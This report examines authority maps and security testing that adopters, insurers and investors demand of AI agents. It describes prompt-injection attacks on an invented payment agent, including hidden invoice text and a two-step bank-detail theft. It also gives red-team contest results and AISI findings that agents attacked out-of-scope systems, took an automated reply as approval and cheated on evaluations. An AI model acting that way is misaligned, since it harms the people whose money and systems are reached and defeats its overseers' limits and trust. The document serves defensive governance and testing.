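# Private requirements for AI agents: authority maps and security testing demanded by adopters, insurers and investors

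## What private parties can require before an AI agent is deployed

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through software tools, for example by sending a payment or editing a customer's record. The adopter is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business, whether it built the agent or bought it from a supplier. Before the agent goes live, the project may need approval from a risk department, an order from a customer, cover from an insurer or money from an investor. Any of these private parties can require two pieces of evidence first: a written record of what the agent is allowed to do, and the results of a test in which someone tried to make it exceed those limits. These conditions rest on contract and commercial judgement, so no regulator has to order them, although regulators' guidance can influence what private parties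 ask for.

### What sets an agent apart

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text, which gives a person a chance to notice errors before acting on it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey based on a survey of companies, counts as agents only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for the financial sector, similarly defines them as autonomous systems that plan, reason and pursue complex goals independently (reproduced in TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026).

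Ordinary business software also acts without a person in the loop. A payroll program pays thousands of people every month, but its programmers fixed the steps in advance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, uses this difference to separate agents from automation. It says an agent suits a task whose goal and constraints a team can describe but whose steps the team can't, and it counts any fully scripted workflow as automation, however complicated. Because an agent's steps aren't fixed, nobody can list beforehand everything it will try, so testers can only sample its behavior instead of working through the branches as they can with a payroll program.

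The risk then depends on what the agent can reach. A model that can only read the staff handbook does little damage when it goes wrong. The same model is more dangerous in a consequential workflow, a business process where a wrong action costs money, exposes data, interrupts a service or harms a person. Money sent to a fraudster may not come back, a firm cannot take back customer records that a stranger has copied, and one bad network setting can cut off every customer who depends on the affected equipment. Speed makes these harms worse. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the FSB's warning that such risks can "materialise at great speed", and that an agent could stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in. The World Economic Forum points out that if many agents in a company run on the same model, a single flaw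 in it can affect them all at once.

Large firms have adopted agents quickly, though the measured pace depends on the survey question. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), a survey of 204 leaders of US firms in the same revenue range, found that 53% had deployed agents, about the same share as in the previous quarter. KPMG's figure is probably higher because "deploying" includes firms that run an agent in one part of the business and have not tried to expand its use.

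Neither figure shows how much the agents are allowed to do. In November 2026, PYMNTS, a publisher of research on payments and commerce, reported that 89% of the large US companies in its study use agents in some form, but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently, and 78% would confine them to reading company directories. PYMNTS's summary gives no sample size, so the exact shares deserve little weight. It is still plausible that many firms using agents have not yet given them much authority, and that the arguments about conditions are mostly about giving them more.

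### Authority and the ways to limit it

An AI agent's authority map records what the agent may read, change, approve and spend, on whose behalf, within which limits, and who is accountable for the agent. For an agent that reads suppliers' emailed invoices and pays them, the map might allow payments to suppliers on an approved list, up to a fixed sum a day, and forbid the agent from changing the list.

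Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its approved task needs. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox and queue payments, so it should not be able to delete messages or open personnel files. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security managers, borrows two examples from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. An agent that queries a database gets read-only access, and an agent that summarises email cannot send or delete messages.

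These limits matter even when everyone inside the firm is honest, because of prompt injection. An attacker places text in an email, document or web page, and the agent reads it and follows it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might add white text on a white background to an invoice, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, and developers have found it hard to separate the two reliably.

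Runtime enforcement does not rely on the model's judgement. Software outside the model checks each action against the agent's authority when the agent attempts it. If the payment system compares every account number with the approved list, the white-on-white line has no effect, however the model interprets it. Instructing the agent never to pay unknown accounts is much weaker protection, because other text may override that instruction. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the FSB, describes agents as "decision-capable actors under delegated, scoped authority". The bank argues that agents' behaviour may take shape only as they run, so controls fixed before launch can be insufficient for the riskier ones.

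Security testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make the agent leak data or act outside its authority. For higher-risk uses, JPMorgan Chase recommends testing whether someone can induce an agent to leave its defined purpose or exceed its authorisation, including through the databases, tools and other agents around the model. A tester of the invoice agent would send it the doctored invoice and see where the money went. Testers need a written authority map to tell a breach from an unusual but permitted action, and until the map is tested it records only what the firm intended.

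"Authority map" is not an established term, and similar documents go by several names. JPMorgan Chase writes of an agent's "scope of authority" and "delegated authority". The World Economic Forum proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. A form published on GitHub, *Template: Agent Action Authorization Matrix*, has fields for allowed actions, prohibited actions, hard limits and the tests an agent must pass before release. These overlap only partly. JPMorgan Chase's phrases refer to the limits themselves, wherever the bank records them, while the World Economic Forum's profile has seven sections and also covers test evidence, incident history and signatures. *Security Autonomy Matrix* centres on autonomy, meaning how independently the agent may use its authority. An agent can have authority to make payments but almost no autonomy, because a person approves each one. An insurer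 or customer who asks only whether a firm has "documented its agents' authority" could therefore get a yes from firms with very different documents.

### Who can say no, and what it costs

An adopter can use the purchase contract to require test results, a description of the supplier's controls and perhaps a promise to hand over logs after an incident. A supplier that refuses risks losing the sale, but the adopter would then have to find another product or do without. An opinion article in Observer argues that large companies already impose risk requirements on their vendors and have the purchasing power to do the same for AI, preferably on terms they agree among themselves.

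This power may not extend as far as the article suggests. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that its control over bought-in agents may depend on information and technical capabilities that only suppliers can provide, and it suggested policy expectations that would hold suppliers to minimum controls and adequate transparency. A bank of that size would have less need for such policy if suppliers provided everything it requested, though it may simply prefer one common minimum to many separate negotiations. Where a few companies supply the leading models, an adopter's threat to switch suppliers is weak. When an adopter builds the agent itself, its contract with the supplier also covers less, because it applies only to the underlying model or platform. Building in-house is already common for software in general. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents reported that their organisation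 had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build it with AI coding tools.

That leaves more to internal deployment approval, in which the adopter's risk, compliance and security staff question the team that wants the agent. The World Economic Forum describes this as a series of gates. The business unit defines the agent's role and remains accountable for outcomes, developers document what the system can do and where it fails, and the risk and compliance functions must approve the design before preparations for release begin. A profile that does not meet the criteria goes back to the team. If the agent is refused, the firm loses time and whatever savings it expected, and the department that refused it may also lose some standing. This is the weakness of the arrangement, because everyone involved has the same employer and a risk manager who blocks the chief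 executive's favourite project has no outside support.

Firms do hold agents back at this stage. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, described plans to deploy agents that run for hours at a time during 2026, but said that security concerns meant longer-running ones were not yet ready for corporate use, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In an earlier KPMG quarterly survey of 130 US business leaders, 75% put security, compliance and auditability among the most critical requirements for deployment. Approval rules may also be tightening. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents whose organisation let automated checks alone approve certain changes to live systems,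 or was preparing to do so within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Company policy seldom changes that fast, so part of the drop may reflect a different mix of respondents.

An insurer asks its questions on the application form and again at renewal. The adopter answers them, or the supplier does if it is seeking liability cover. A firm that will not answer, or whose answers the insurer dislikes, may face a higher premium, an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy) or no cover at all. It can still deploy the agent, but it bears any uninsured losses itself. A large bank may tolerate that, but a small supplier may not survive without cover if its customers insist on it. Insurers also have a reason not to be too strict, because they lose a premium each time they turn an applicant away. Observer cites cyber insurance as a precedent, where insurers made multi-factor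 authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a condition of cover. If an insurer discovers a false answer after a loss, it may contest the claim.

Of these parties, investors have the least direct control over an agent. A venture fund can ask a start-up for its authority records and test results during due diligence, and founders who refuse may lose the investment. A shareholder in a listed company can put a proposal about AI oversight to a vote, and the board has to respond to it. The board can often ignore the result with little consequence, because many such votes are advisory and a shareholder who sells in protest only passes the shares to another investor. A vote also concerns the company as a whole and is unlikely to settle which mailbox an agent may read. A purchase contract or an internal approval can keep a particular agent out of a particular workflow, whereas insurers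 and investors mostly change the cost of deploying it.

### From a requirement to a prevented harm

For any of these conditions to improve safety, five things have to happen:

1. A party with something to withhold asks for the authority map or the test.
2. The firm answers truthfully.
3. Someone competent checks the answer against the real system.
4. The system changes as a result: the firm removes an access right, say, or adds a check on payments.
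5. The change prevents a harm that would otherwise have occurred.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the five links held in four cases out of five, the whole chain would hold in about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five figure is only illustrative, but the multiplication explains how a requirement can look sound at every stage and still achieve little.

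A firm may not answer an insurer's questions truthfully, since every company, as Observer notes, has reasons to underreport its own incidents or settle for weak standards. Firms will also give wrong answers by mistake. Employees can now build agents with tools that require little programming, and the World Economic Forum describes how these prototypes spread from team to team if they prove useful. The compliance officer who fills in the insurer's form may not know about many of them.

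Checks can become a formality over time. The World Economic Forum warns that people who supervise agents tire and come to defer to the machine's recommendation. JPMorgan Chase advises firms to look through their records of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping. Both are discussing staff who approve an agent's individual actions, but an analyst reviewing fifty suppliers' questionnaires is under much the same pressure.

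A check can also find a weakness without getting it fixed. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down the British bank Barings with concealed losses of about £827 million. He ran its Singapore trading operation and also controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. Internal auditors had flagged this weakness the year before, according to Observer, but management did not deal with it in time. It is harder to spot a requirement that changes nothing because a careful firm had already restricted its agents. That firm will pass every review, and the requirement then gets credit for a safety measure it did not cause.

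The last link is the hardest to establish. An agent tested in March may behave differently in June because the supplier has updated the underlying model. JPMorgan Chase includes this possibility among the dependencies firms should assess. The World Economic Forum adds that several agents working together can breach a policy even if each component has passed its own certification. Refusing to deploy an agent avoids most of these difficulties, but the work must still be done. If the agent would have paid invoices, for example, a clerk or older program will have to pay them and will also make mistakes. The benefit of refusing therefore depends on how those mistakes compare with the agent's.

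## How an agent's authority is mapped and tested

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its 400 suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, edits supplier records and releases payments of up to $5,000 each and $50,000 a day. When a clerk did this work, the company relied partly on unwritten safeguards. The clerk knew most of the suppliers and would have asked a colleague before sending money somewhere unusual. The company can't count on these safeguards with the agent, so the agent's authority map needs more detail than the clerk's job description did.

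### The map of an invented payment agent

A first draft might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable answers for results; a risk manager decides on any increase in authority |
| Identity and credentials | The agent's own account, with a key to the payments system that lasts one hour |
| Data read | Invoice mailbox, supplier records, purchase orders |
| Actions | Match invoices to orders, edit supplier records, release payments |
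| Limits | $5,000 per payment, $50,000 per day |
| Actions needing approval | Any payment above $5,000 goes to the finance manager |
| Prohibited actions | Adding suppliers, deleting emails or logs, opening payroll files |
| Sub-agents | One, which extracts text from scanned invoices and cannot reach the payments system |
| Logs | Every read, edit and payment, in storage the agent cannot alter |
| Means of stopping it | The finance manager or the engineer on call can revoke the key and freeze queued payments |
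| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if the model, tools or limits change |

The first row names two people because they want different things. The head of accounts payable wants invoices paid on time and will be tempted to raise the limit whenever a queue builds up. The World Economic Forum's playbook likewise has a separate risk owner, who approves the agent's initial authority and any expansion of it.

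The agent has its own account because an agent that borrows a clerk's login inherits everything the clerk could do, and an investigator can't tell from the logs which of them did what. Its key is short-lived for a similar reason. *The Agent Access Model*, a design proposal by Silverlock on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, recommends issuing a credential for one task and letting it expire when the task ends. It also recommends tying the credential to a second key that the model never sees, so that a thief who copies only the credential can't use it elsewhere. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this kind of network control, and the article contains no trial results, but the reasoning about credentials is easy to check without them.

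Each data source the agent reads is a route by which someone can give it false instructions. Anyone can write to the invoice mailbox, for example, while only staff can write to the purchase orders. A careful map-maker would therefore note who can write to each source.

The World Economic Forum proposes that a sub-agent, meaning an agent that another agent calls, may do only what both agents have permission to do, and that no agent can pass on authority it lacks. The text extractor therefore can't make payments even when the payment agent calls it. In the playbook, the Forum also asks for a limit on how many other agents an agent may start, and for a list of the agent's connections to outside tools, with the conditions for revoking each one.

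Silverlock says the logs should come from the systems around the model, not from the model's own account of its work, because an attacker whose text can change what the agent does can also change what it reports. He wants each log entry to distinguish reading from editing or deleting, and to identify the task and the person the agent acted for.

Stopping the agent is harder than the table suggests. If the engineer revokes the key at 10:00, that does not bring back payments sent at 9:59, and others may be in a batch that the bank will process at noon. The entry therefore mentions queued payments as well as the key. The World Economic Forum expects firms to test pausing, revoking and rolling back before the agent goes live.

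### Two permitted actions that add up to a theft

The draft looks cautious if a reviewer reads it one row at a time. It also lets an outsider steal $150,000.

The attacker emails an invoice in a real supplier's name, with text claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier's record, then pays $5,000 to the account on record. The map permits both actions, and the payment is within the limit and needs no approval. The company agreed to each permission separately, but it would never have agreed to let the same agent choose the account and send the money.

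Ten such payments exhaust the daily limit of $50,000, so three days without detection could bring the loss to $150,000. The actual loss may be lower, because the attacker needs enough real or forged invoices to reach the limit each day, and matching invoices against purchase orders would stop many of the forged ones. But detection could take longer than three days, since a supplier whose payment was diverted may not complain until the invoice is overdue.

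Reviewing an agent's actions one at a time tends to miss risks that arise from a sequence of actions. The World Economic Forum's playbook has a register of consequential actions that records, among other things, whether each one is reversible. Editing a bank account number may look like a minor clerical permission because someone can type the old number back in, but a payment then sent to the new account often can't be reversed.

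Accountants have long dealt with the problem by dividing the steps between people. Barings lacked this control when Nick Leeson both traded and ran the office that recorded his trades. In the payment example, the agent could propose a change of bank details, but the supplier database would not accept it until a second approver, who could not release payments, had phoned the supplier. Payments to that supplier would wait until then.

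The approver has to use a phone number already on file, because the attacker can print any number on the invoice. But the agent may edit supplier records, including phone numbers, so an attacker could have the number changed on Monday and the bank account on Tuesday. The approver would then call the attacker to ask whether the new account was genuine. To prevent this, the hold has to cover changes to contact details too. That blocks the attack unless the approver skips the call or someone at the supplier is involved in the fraud.

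A reviewer can look for such chains systematically. Suppose the agent has six actions: reading the mailbox, reading supplier records, matching invoices, editing contact details, editing bank details and releasing payments. These form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, which a reviewer could check in an afternoon. They also form 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered sequences of three different actions, including the trick with the phone number. Checking all 120 is tedious but possible. An agent with 40 tools has 59,280 such sequences, too many for anyone to read through, which is a practical reason to give an agent few tools.

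The company could instead have a person approve every payment, but that would probably work less well. If the agent makes 40 payments a day, the approver has to review about 10,000 a year, nearly all of them fine. Silverlock compares this with the permission prompts in Windows, which appeared so often that users clicked through them without reading. By contrast, if each of 400 suppliers changes banks once every five years, the company gets 80 requests a year, few enough for someone to make a proper phone call for each.

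A second AI agent would be a poor substitute for a human second approver. If both agents run on the same model, they may well accept the same fraudulent invoice. The World Economic Forum's criterion is that no critical boundary should depend solely on AI oversight.

Silverlock offers a software control for a related problem, in which an agent reads something confidential and then sends it out. In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers, and the surrounding software closes the agent's channels to the processor and its support desk before the model sees the report. When the agent then follows an instruction planted in a ledger and tries to attach the account history to a support case, the request fails. The same idea could stop the payment agent from paying any supplier whose record it had edited during the same task. But in Silverlock's design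 the lost authority can return with the next authorised task, so an attacker could wait a day. To prevent that, the company needs a hold on the supplier's record that lasts until the approver lifts it.

### Declared limits and enforced limits

So far the $5,000 limit is only written down. Whether the agent can pay more depends on the credential it holds and on any software that checks its requests. The bank may have issued the company a payment key that works for transfers of up to $250,000. If the agent uses that key and the $5,000 limit appears only in the map and the agent's instructions, the agent can send $250,000 in a single transfer.

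A credential alone usually can't enforce the company's rules, because it only grants or denies access to the payments system, while the rules cover the amount, the recipient and the daily total. Software therefore has to check each request at runtime. Silverlock adds that the software must then carry out exactly the request it checked, because otherwise the amount or recipient could change between the check and the payment. The daily total also needs a single shared counter. If the company runs two copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the real daily limit is $100,000.

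The simplest remedy is to add an "enforced by" column to the map. An empty cell there is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can find. The form on GitHub, *Template*, has such a column for prohibited actions, and another for the alert that an attempt should trigger. The World Economic Forum considers the design of controls finished only when every boundary has a technical enforcement point.

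Some cells will stay empty for good reasons. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 papers, standards and official frameworks on agents and found a recurring gap between the rules that organisations adopt and the point in a system where something can actually block an action. They propose four questions about any rule:

- Can the system observe the event before or as it happens?
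- Is the rule clear enough for software to decide?
- Is there time to intervene without defeating the task?
- If not, can someone reconstruct afterwards what happened?

A rule should be enforced at runtime if the answers to the first three questions are yes. The $5,000 limit passes easily. "Pay only for goods that have arrived" passes if the warehouse records deliveries in a system the checking software can read, and otherwise it fails the first question. "Read only the emails you need" is too vague to enforce live, but an auditor can examine the logs afterwards. A ban on the AI supplier training on the company's invoices has to go in the contract, because the training would happen on someone else's computers. Koch and Wellbrock ran no experiments, and their four questions help sort rules, but nobody has measured their effect on safety. The questions do discourage the common habit of writing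 every rule into the prompt and treating it as enforced.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered in the summer of 2026 that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events, reports that the task prompt had identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

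An authority map for that test would have had "systems outside the test networks" in the row for prohibited actions, with the "enforced by" column blank. Somebody might have noticed the blank and restricted the connection. But the map alone could not have stopped the agents, because their prompt already listed the forbidden systems and a better-organised list would not have restricted the connection.

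Maps are also limited when someone steals a credential. Suppose the invented company rents its payment agent from a supplier that stores the payment key on its own servers. A thief who steals the key from those servers doesn't need to trick the agent. The map can help the company quickly see what the key opens and who can revoke it, and it might have led the company to ask earlier why the supplier needed to hold a long-lived key. Preventing the theft or making the key useless to the thief takes other measures, such as a short lifetime or the second key that Silverlock recommends.

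### From the map to a test plan

A tester can then try to break each entry in the map. The GitHub form requires two kinds of test before release. In negative tests, someone attempts a prohibited action and checks that the system blocks and logs it. Positive tests confirm that permitted actions still work and that alerts reach the right people. A buyer can also use published tests, such as those in AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents.

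The payment limit needs more than one test. The tester would try $5,000.00, $5,000.01, and a foreign invoice whose value depends on the exchange rate. With the day's total at $46,000, the tester would submit two $3,000 payments at the same instant, because either one alone fits under the daily limit but both together exceed it. The tester would also split a $20,000 bill into four payments of $5,000. The draft map doesn't cover split bills, so the tester can't tell whether the agent has broken a rule. The owner has to decide what the rule is and add it to the map, so testing can improve the map before anyone finds a fault in the software.

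To test the row on stopping the agent, the tester revokes the key mid-batch and counts the payments that still go out. The tester also asks the sub-agent to release a payment, which the payments system should refuse. The tester tries the two-step theft in a separate test, with the steps a day apart.

The most important tests concern the sources that outsiders can write to. After sending a doctored invoice, the tester should judge the result from the payments system and the logs, and ignore what the agent says it did. Research that Koch and Wellbrock reviewed found that models which refuse a request in words don't reliably refrain from the matching action when they have tools. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to check the agent's claims of success.

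These tests should run in a copy of the real system with dummy bank accounts. The World Economic Forum asks for a test environment that mirrors production but prevents irreversible actions, with every result tied to a particular configuration. It concedes that such copies never reproduce all the complications of live operation. For example, a tester who omits the old supplier database because it is awkward to copy may miss the only place where the hold on bank changes doesn't work.

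### What a clean result is worth

A fixed rule is easier to test than a model's behaviour. Software that rejects payments above $5,000 gives the same answer to the same input, so a few well-chosen cases near the limit are enough to check most of what matters. A model may respond differently to two invoices that look alike to a person, or even to the same invoice twice, so the tester needs to run many trials and analyse the results statistically.

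If an agent has an unknown probability *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest plausible *p* after such a run, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

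After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore one in 1,000. The example agent makes 40 payments a day, or about 10,000 in a working year, so the test result is consistent with up to 10 bad payments a year, worth as much as $50,000 in total. The true number may be zero, but a supplier that advertises "3,000 tests, no failures" has not shown that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

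If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 16 failures in 10,000. Developers are likely to fix the fault, rerun the same tests and report no failures. The rerun shows that they fixed that fault, but only new cases could restore the original bound, because the developers now know which cases are in the test.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests are independent. Running 3,000 copies of one invoice is closer to running one test than 3,000. And if the tester draws the invoices from last year's post, the bound applies only to ordinary invoices, not to one that a criminal writes later.

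An attacker needs only one success. If each try independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 tries, it is about 95%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a 1% failure rate, which would be excellent for a clerk, is poor protection against an attacker.

Controls outside the model can lower the attacker's chance of success. If the company blocks a sender after ten suspicious invoices, and the attacker can't easily start again under another name, that chance falls from 63% to about 10%. If the second approver instead catches 19 out of 20 false changes of bank details, the chance per try drops from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is about 5%. These figures are invented and again assume that each try is independent. In practice, an approver who has seen five bogus requests in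 a week will probably check the sixth more carefully, though a bored approver may pay less attention.

### What attackers achieved in public competitions

The largest public body of data on attacks against agents comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, AISI and several universities and research groups, describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. The organisers built 44 simulated deployments with made-up tools and data, ran them on 22 models and hid the models' names. An automated judge scored the entries, and human experts at AISI were available for appeals.

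Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. Every model repeatedly committed every type of violation that the organisers had targeted. When participants typed to the agent directly, they got it to take a forbidden action in 4.2% of sessions. The rate was 36.8% when they hid the instruction in material that the agent read, as a criminal would with an invoice sent to the payment agent. These two rates are per session, and a participant could try several times in a session, so they run higher than the rate per attempt.

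The researchers then tried 4,700 successful attacks from the contest on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. After ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Because the attacks were chosen for having worked, these figures overstate a random attacker's chances, but they may be about right for an attacker who collects attacks that have worked on other models. The researchers also found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance, so a company can't assume that paying for a stronger model makes its agent more resistant.

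*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest limited to instructions hidden in outside material. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Some improvement since the first contest is plausible, but these rates aren't directly comparable with its 36.8%. The second contest counted attempts rather than sessions, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent also met conditions for concealing what it had done. On the other hand, participants could see the whole conversation, which a criminal sending invoices by email usually can't.

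Even at the lowest of these rates, an attacker who can try repeatedly has decent odds. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is about 39%. At 8.5% per try, ten tries give a chance of about 59%.

Model developers now use such tests before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, includes several outside evaluations by Gray Swan, among them tests of prompt injection and a public bug bounty. An adopter can reasonably ask a supplier for results like these. But they come from testing the model with somebody else's tools, and the invented company's safety depends heavily on its own approved accounts and its hold on bank changes. A model that is fooled one time in 50 may be acceptable only with those controls in place, and the company has to test the complete system to find out whether it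 is.

### When the agent goes out of bounds by itself

AISI has also tested whether agents exceed their authority when no attacker is using prompt injection to trick them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 28 September. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave OpenAI's models a security task inside a simulation and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. It recorded whether a model went on to attack software outside the task's scope by tampering with code that other people would install.

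Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Unless GPT-5.5 was run many times, its true rate could still be close to Sol's. Zero attacks in 50 runs, for instance, would allow a rate of up to 6% under the 3/*n* rule. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

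Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The payment agent could make the same mistake if the approval listed in the map reached it as a message. The second approver should instead record the decision in the supplier database, which then accepts or rejects the change whether or not the agent thinks it was approved.

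The 29.2% was measured with the filters off, so it doesn't measure the rate for the product that customers use. AISI's main caveat was that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation, which could raise or lower the figure. AISI still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI got the opposite ranking in its own test. After agents from one of its evaluations broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised targets. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI also reports in its system card, a technical safety document, that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

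Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI modelled its test on a known incident, and it may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure without eliminating the behaviour AISI saw in a different setting. But a customer looking for the model that stays within its limits would have picked Astra from OpenAI's figure alone and Sol from AISI's. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although they are in the system card. Socket is a security vendor with its own interest in the subject, but a risk department should still ask for the full system card and at least one test that the developer did not design.

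### Why old results expire

A test result describes one version of an agent, with one set of tools, against the attackers active at the time. All three change, and the company may not notice when the attackers do.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved the network in every run it completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A company that had tested the same network with Sol as the simulated attacker could have declared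 it safe.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a faulty router setting let the models reach internal services from a position AISI had not intended. Even expert evaluators therefore had an inaccurate picture of what their agents could reach. Breaking into a network also differs from fooling a payment agent with an invoice. Still, the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, thought the change large enough to advise organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

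Human attackers also adapt, by seeing which invoices fail and altering the next one. Their hundredth try is therefore better than their first, and the calculation that assumes independent tries may understate their chances. A fixed set of test attacks doesn't reproduce this improvement. AISI has also found that allowing agents more computing power changes the capability that an evaluation measures, and an attacker with more money than the tester may find weaknesses the tester missed. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and how much computing power they used.

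Model updates are easier to plan for, provided the supplier announces them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods and added new rounds of automated attacks. An adopter can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping every hostile invoice that has worked and sending them all to each new version. If the new version resists them all, the adopter knows that the old vulnerabilities are fixed but has learned little about new ones, so it also needs to try new attacks. It also needs a contract that obliges the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

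Companies are more likely to approve a new tool without scrutiny than any other change. Suppose the invented company lets its agent send messages to answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The six actions become seven, and the 30 ordered pairs become 42. One of the new pairs is reading a supplier's bank details and then sending them to a stranger. The earlier tests remain accurate, but none of them covers this pair. The World Economic Forum treats new tools, incidents and changes of scope or authority as reasons to authorise the agent again.

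Silverlock suggests using the logs to review an agent's permissions between tasks. If the agent hasn't used a permission for months, its owner should consider removing that permission, after checking that it isn't meant for a rare emergency. Repeatedly refused requests are weaker evidence for adding a permission, because an attacker can make the agent repeat a forbidden request until it looks like a normal part of the job.

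Controls outside the model remain valid longer than test scores. The hold on bank changes, for example, doesn't depend on which model runs the agent, so a model update doesn't weaken it. But an engineer could accidentally bypass it, for example by adding a tool that imports supplier records in bulk and writes straight to the database. The hold would still pass its old test, in which the agent edits one record through the usual screen, so the tester has to try the new route as well.

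## Banks: JPMorgan Chase's conditions and the US restrictions of autumn 2026

Banks move other people's money, can't reverse many of their mistakes, and already employ large departments that approve or refuse new systems. In 2026 they had to decide what three kinds of agents could do: those they ran themselves, those they bought from suppliers, and those that customers sent to log in on their behalf. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, described how it governs its own and bought-in agents in its July letter to the FSB. In the autumn, several US banks restricted agents.

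### Eight practices for governing agents

On 10 June 2026 the FSB (2026) published 12 draft "sound practices" for AI in finance. It "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them and took comments until 22 July. The draft covers company-wide governance, the risks at each stage of development and deployment, and the risks from cyberattacks and suppliers, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. JPMorgan Chase replied on the last day with its own eight practices for agents, which it considers broadly in line with the FSB's.

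| Practice | What a firm would do | Main verb in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and traceability | Tell an agent's actions apart from those of people and ordinary software, and record the basis for them | "should adopt" |
| Containment | Restrict the systems, data sources and other agents it can reach | "should consider" |
| Identity, delegated authority and least privilege | Give it an owner, an identity and only the access its purpose needs | "should consider" |
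| Runtime enforcement | Check actions before they take effect, without presuming that the agent, its user or its sources are trustworthy | "should consider" |
| Escalation boundaries | Define when it must stop, ask or hand over | "should consider" |
| Evaluation and continuous assurance | Test it before launch and monitor it afterwards | "should evaluate" |
| Circuit breakers and human override | Keep the ability to halt it, and plan for its failure | "should consider" |
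| Named human accountability | Name the people who answer for it | "should assign" |

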